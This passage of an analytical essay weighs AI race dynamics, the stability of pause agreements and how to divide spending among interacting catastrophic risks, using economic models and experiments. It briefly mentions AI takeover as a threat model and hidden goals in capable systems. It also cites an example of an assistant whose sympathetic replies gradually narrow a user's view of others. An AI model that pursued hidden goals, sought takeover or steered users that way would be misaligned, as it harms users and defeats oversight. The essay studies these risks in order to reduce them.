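Delay can also be irreversible. Deaths from diseases that AI might have cured are permanent, which is the basis of Bostrom's case for haste, and a country that gives up its lead may never regain it. In the worked example, waiting beats deploying now by 4, so a 3% chance that delay causes a permanent loss of 150 would make deploying now the better choice.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a rival can make waiting worthless. Suppose that a misaligned system would ruin both countries, that the first to succeed gains lasting dominance, and that the rival will deploy if its opponent does not. Waiting then means coming second without avoiding the risk of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever deploys, going first adds an 80% chance of dominance. The expected harm from catastrophe is the same either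 way, so it cancels out of the comparison, and a worse catastrophe would not deter either country from deploying.

The argument holds only if one country's restraint leaves the total risk unchanged. If a second hurried programme adds to the danger, or if a country that slows down leads its rival to hurry less, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan also assumes that the race is already under way, but cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which countries choose before it starts. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

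*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the paper on risk ceilings, compares pausing alone with pausing together. In its scenario, the leading country is six months ahead, but the follower gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe. In the first column of results, the danger in both countries ends when either one finishes developing its AI, perhaps because that country can then defend against the other's systems. In the second, each country's programme remains dangerous until it finishes.

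| Policy | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months without safety research | 71% | 96% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months with safety research | 27% | not reported |
| Both pause for 24 months with safety research | 7% | 79% |

A 12-month joint pause is hardly safer than the leader pausing alone for the same time. But a joint pause can last longer, because the follower would overtake a leader that stopped alone for more than a year. Most of the benefit disappears if the first country to finish cannot make the other's AI safe. Gan presents all these figures as illustrations, not estimates.

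An agreement also becomes harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarted would advance faster. A country that was behind would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it restarted after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors would have less time to discover the breach, so monitoring would have to become more intensive and expensive.

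In Gan's main example, both countries gain enough from the agreement to pay for that monitoring until about month 19. Halving the cost extends this to about month 32, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same verified safety research, it can last until about month 25. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and no agreement would hold at the original monitoring cost.

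Those durations assume that the governments see a 40% chance of catastrophe if both race. With the 80% from the table, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting even after a breach. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from then until about month ten. With a 28% chance, the countries gain so little from cooperating that, at the same monitoring cost, the agreement lasts only a few days.

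## Choosing which risks to reduce when they interact

A pause or a safety programme uses resources that could go towards other dangers. Advocates of tackling every AI risk at once reply that the budget can grow. But even if society can spend as much as it likes, and each safeguard would be worth its cost if it were the only one, it can be best to leave one danger alone.

### Two disasters and two safeguards

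In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) ask which disasters a society should avert when it faces several. They measure the benefit of averting a disaster by willingness to pay, the largest share of present and future consumption that people would give up to remove the risk.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly strike on the same future date unless society prevents them, and each will halve consumption. Consumption is 1 today. On that date it will be 1 if society averts both catastrophes, 1/2 if it averts one and 1/4 if it averts neither. Relative risk aversion (θ) is 2, so welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption. Doing nothing therefore gives total welfare of −1 − 4 = −5. A safeguard takes the same share of consumption in both periods.

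People facing a single catastrophe would give up 33% of their consumption to avert it. If they faced two, they would give up 40% to avert one of them, because the remaining one, called a background risk, will make them poorer, and poorer people suffer more from a further loss. They would give up 60% to avert both, which is less than twice 40%.

Suppose that each safeguard costs 35% of consumption. Since each is worth 40%, both would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. The table shows total welfare at that cost and at a cost of 5%.

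| Catastrophes averted | Welfare if each safeguard costs 35% | Welfare if each costs 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | −5 |
| One | −4.62 | −3.16 |
| Both | −4.73 | −2.22 |

If averting each catastrophe costs 35%, society should avert exactly one. Averting the second is worth 40% while the first is still a threat. Once the first is averted, that background risk is gone, and people would give up only 33% of what they have left to avert the second.

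In this example, society should avert both risks if each safeguard costs less than a third of consumption, so it should avert both at 5%. It should avert only one if each safeguard costs between a third and 40%, and neither if each costs more than 40%.

### When small costs add up

Martin and Pindyck then let disasters strike at random and more than once. If society is already going to avert one kind of disaster, it should also avert a second only if:

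benefit of averting the second ÷ its cost > 1 + benefit of averting the first

The benefits and costs here are proportional changes in utility. When θ is 2, averting a disaster has a benefit of 1 if people would give up half their consumption to avert it, so the second safeguard's benefit has to be twice its cost. If they would give up only 1% to avert the first disaster, the second safeguard's benefit has to be just 1% more than its cost. When θ is 1, this extra requirement disappears and society can judge each safeguard separately.

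Many small safeguards can have the same effect as a few large ones. Suppose there are dozens of possible disasters, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Society should avert 17 of them if θ is 2, at a total cost of about 23% of consumption, but only six if θ is 4.

Dealing with the worst danger first and then moving down the list can also go wrong. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting the first of three disasters is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Averting either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, and averting all three would be better than stopping there. But the best plan is to avert only the second and third, because averting both does more good than averting the first, at a similar cost.

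Martin and Pindyck also applied rough figures to seven real dangers, not including AI: a very deadly virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting each would cost between 1% and 4% of consumption, and each passes a cost-benefit test by itself. When θ is 2, society should still not pay to avert earthquakes or the climate catastrophe. Earthquake protection costs 1% of consumption and is worth only 1.1%. When θ is 4, averting the climate catastrophe becomes worthwhile, but averting bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes is not.

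A low-cost safeguard may therefore still be left out if its benefits barely exceed its cost, but it will usually be included if its benefits are several times its cost. Audits and safety research could easily meet that standard, since even Jones's figure of 1% of GDP is at the bottom of this range of costs. A long pause in AI development might not, especially if society is already paying for other expensive precautions.

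Most AI safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, which can strengthen the case for working on every risk. In Martin and Pindyck's model, if θ is 2, people who would pay 40% of consumption to remove a risk would pay 25% to halve it. If the first reductions in each risk are almost free and the last ones are prohibitively expensive, the best plan reduces every risk to some extent. If instead each further reduction takes the same proportion of remaining consumption, the best plan usually removes some risks completely, ignores others and partly reduces at most one. AI safety research is probably closer to the first case, though nobody has measured how its returns change with spending.

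### Pandemics and recessions

The 2015 model treats every disaster as a loss of consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, extended it to pandemics, which kill some people and leave the survivors about as rich as before. They value each life at seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime, a mid-range estimate. With that value and a θ of 2, a pandemic that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

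They compare pandemics with economic crises that permanently reduce consumption. In the milder of their two main cases, a pandemic arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population, roughly the American death rate in the 1918 influenza pandemic. With θ at 3, people would give up about 10% of consumption to avoid all future pandemics, about 23% to avoid all future economic crises, and less than 31% to avoid both.

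About 40% of the willingness to pay to avoid pandemics comes from the background risk of economic crises. If the economy were perfectly stable, people would give up only about 6% of consumption to avoid pandemics. An analyst who considers one danger in isolation can therefore undervalue a safeguard against it. But if the analyst values each safeguard as though all the other dangers remain, adding up those values overstates what the safeguards are worth together.

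These results depend on some people surviving. An economic crisis makes a pandemic safeguard more valuable because the crisis leaves people poorer. A second danger that might kill everyone makes the safeguard less valuable, since preventing extinction from one cause does little good if another soon causes it.

### Several ways to go extinct

Humanity has to survive every extinction risk it faces, so if the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out how to divide a budget to maximize that product.

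Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project would raise the chance of surviving both to 3.6% (9% × 40%), and the second would raise it to 3.2% (4% × 80%). The first is better, even though it adds only five percentage points and the second adds 40, because it more than doubles one of the two chances while the second exactly doubles the other.

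Elga and colleagues define the addressability of a risk as the increase in the chance of surviving it that the whole budget would buy. They assume that half the money would buy half the increase. The best division of the budget then depends on one number for each risk:

ratio = chance of surviving the risk ÷ addressability

Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio, which is humanity's chance of surviving the risk divided by how much spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance. For example, suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving risk X, which the whole budget could raise by 25 percentage points, and a 60% chance of surviving risk Y, which the same budget could raise by 24 points. The ratios are 2 for X and 2.5 for Y, so the first dollar should go to X.

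Spending on a risk also raises its ratio, because the chance of surviving it improves. Once X has received half the budget, its ratio reaches 2.5, the same as Y's. The two risks should then share the remaining money equally, so X gets 75% of the budget and Y gets 25%.

### How people divided the money

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people divide money this way. They asked American volunteers to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three extinction risks. The volunteers learned how likely each disaster was and how much the money could reduce its probability. Across two experiments, 2,072 people finished the task and passed an attention check.

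Volunteers spread the money too evenly. On a measure of spread that gives an equal three-way split a score of 1.10, the best allocations in the first experiment averaged 0.83 and the volunteers' allocations averaged 1.03. Volunteers gave more to the risks that money could reduce most, but too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive.

In the second experiment, some volunteers saw the chances of survival instead of the chances of disaster. Others also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival, which they needed to compare the risks. Neither change improved their choices. Of those who saw the multiplying factors, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others, so the numbers may have confused many people.

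An official who wants to fund a little of everything may therefore be acting out of habit rather than sound reasoning. But the volunteers were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues want to see the experiments repeated with policymakers. They also acknowledge that returns usually diminish in practice, which would justify spreading the money more widely than their formula implies. The chances of survival in the tasks ranged from 1% to 99%, so many of the imaginary worlds were far more dangerous than most experts think the real world is.

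### Why small risks barely interact

Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk makes a large difference only when at least one of those chances is low. If there is a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction, work on other extinction risks loses about 1% of its value, because there is a 1% chance that AI will make it useless. If the chance is 50%, that work loses half its value.

The same is true of programme B, which averts 500,000 expected deaths in a disaster short of extinction. If extinction would come before that disaster, a 1% risk of it lowers the figure to 495,000, and a 50% risk to 250,000. Programmes that help people sooner lose less of their expected benefit. For example, a family that gets its money back after a false fraud accusation benefits this year, even if extinction comes later.

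Other dangers reduce the value of AI safety work in the same way. Ord estimates the total existential risk at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten. If the dangers are independent, these estimates imply that the non-AI dangers lower the value of AI safety work by about 7%. Thorstad's argument about dangers in later centuries uses the same multiplication, but the effect is much larger because the argument covers many centuries.

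AI itself could also cause extinction in several ways. Growiec and Prettner point out that their model covers only an AI takeover, not accidents or deliberate misuse, so the total risk is higher than the one they analyse. If misuse had a 2% chance of causing extinction, preventing a takeover would be only 2% less valuable.

For small risks, the choice therefore depends almost entirely on how much a programme lowers each one. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of surviving one danger and a 95% chance of surviving another, and spending the whole budget on the first would lower that risk by 0.5 percentage points. By Elga and colleagues' ratio, the second danger should get the money if the budget would lower that risk by more than 0.48 points. This threshold is only 4% below 0.5, even though the second risk is five times as large as the first.

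A very high risk from elsewhere also lowers the value of money, because someone who will probably die soon has less reason to save. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. If society pays for safety by giving up consumption that it could enjoy only after the danger had passed, a 50% chance of extinction from another cause halves the value of both the safety work and the money, so society should be willing to pay as much as before.

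These calculations assume that the dangers are independent. Suppose two dangers each have a 5% chance of causing extinction. If they are independent, the total risk is 9.75%, and removing one lowers it to 5%. But both might occur in exactly the same circumstances, for instance if a reckless race between developers led to both a takeover and an engineered plague. The total risk is then 5%, and removing only one danger leaves it unchanged, because the other would still kill everyone. Removing both, or preventing the race, would eliminate that risk. When dangers have a common cause, it can be worth tackling them together even if tackling either one alone would be useless.

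### Smaller harms that accumulate

One risk can also cause another. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken the economy, politics and public trust, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

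She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake content has made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

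One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from Covid-19, so the example is better evidence that a shock can spread quickly than that the damage would be permanent. Even a permanent collapse would probably leave survivors.

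*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could permanently lose power without a final shock, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out protests, new laws and other resistance that could slow or reverse the decline. Jedlička doesn't conclude that the future is safe, because the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke serious conflict. Resistance makes a gradual catastrophe less likely, but it could also cause sudden crises.

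Harms that build up slowly are also easy to overlook. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply may be sympathetic and reasonable, yet over many conversations the assistant may make it harder for the user to consider other explanations. Testing single replies would miss this. If the user became lonelier, it would be hard to tell whether the assistant had contributed or loneliness had led the user to it. The paper does not rank such harms above extinction, but it argues that being harder to see is no reason to take them less seriously.

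The three invented programmes show how strong the causal link would have to be to change the agency's choice. Programme B would avert as many expected deaths as C if about one in 270 of the disasters it targets led to extinction. Programme A would match C if about one in 4,800 of the harms it targets eventually led to extinction.

Those proportions are small enough that someone who believes in accumulative risk could reasonably put A or B first, even if they count only people now alive. They are also too small to check against experience. Kasirzadeh's scenario illustrates how the chain might work but gives no probability for it. She proposes computer simulations and monitoring for early warning signs, which could at least test the earlier links, such as whether fake content makes it harder for governments to respond to a crisis.

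### Safeguards that reduce several risks

Interpretability research, which studies how an AI model's inner workings produce its answers, could reduce several risks at once. An auditor might use it to check whether a fraud detector relies on people's nationality, while a safety team might use similar methods to look for hidden goals in a much more capable system. Kasirzadeh cites interpretability as a method that was first used for social risks and later for existential ones, though she adds that researchers still need to work out what else existential risks require.

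A safeguard that averts both catastrophes avoids the problem in Martin and Pindyck's example, because society pays for it only once. If it cost 35% of consumption, welfare would be −3.08, compared with −4.62 for averting only one catastrophe. It would be worth buying at any cost below 60% of consumption. Martin and Pindyck suggest treating dangers that share a remedy, such as nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, as a single danger.

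A safeguard that reduces several risks isn't necessarily the best use of money, though. Suppose an interpretability programme, D, achieved half of programme A's risk reduction and half of programme C's for the price of one programme. It would avert 22,500 + 400,000 = 422,500 expected deaths, far more than A but fewer than B or C.

### Safeguards that work against each other

Some safeguards reduce one AI risk and increase another. For instance, a government might require AI companies to scan every conversation for signs that someone is planning to make a biological weapon. This could prevent an engineered pandemic, but a government could also search the same conversations for its critics. The harms that accumulate in Kasirzadeh's scenario include a cycle in which governments watch people more closely, people resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance.

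An agency would have to subtract the added harm from the benefit. Suppose scanning lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, as much as programme C does, but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 0.1 points. Scanning would then do more harm than good if such a dictatorship were more than a tenth as bad as extinction. Limiting scans to requests about dangerous pathogens might keep most of the benefit with much less surveillance.

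The same conflict can arise on a smaller scale. To study harms that build up over months, researchers may need companies to keep users' conversations for longer. But keeping them longer could contribute to the growth of personal profiles, which Li and colleagues count among the harms that accumulate.

Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and a network of separate bodies to watch for smaller harms that build up. She regards the two as complementary. They could still conflict if the central authority gained enough power to escape scrutiny, so its design would affect other risks as well as the one it was meant to reduce.

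### Comparing whole budgets

When safeguards affect one another, an agency cannot find the best combination by scoring them one at a time. Martin and Pindyck would compare every combination, 128 of them for seven dangers. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers several complete budgets, each with an estimate of the total remaining risk, so that they don't have to work out in their heads how the risks combine.

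Suppose the agency can now afford two programmes from A, B, C and D. The best pair depends on how interpretability research affects other safety work. The two might overlap, so that D reduces extinction risk by only half as much if the agency also funds C. Or D's findings might make C twice as effective.

| Programmes funded | Expected deaths averted if C and D overlap | If D makes C twice as effective |
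|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| C and D | about 1.02 million | about 2.02 million |
| B and D | about 0.92 million | about 0.92 million |

D comes third when the agency scores each programme separately, but it belongs in the best pair if it makes C twice as effective. If there was no overlap, the agency would choose C and D over B and C as long as D's findings made C at least about 10% more effective. A small trial could help test this by giving some safety researchers the new interpretability tools and comparing their results with those of researchers without them.
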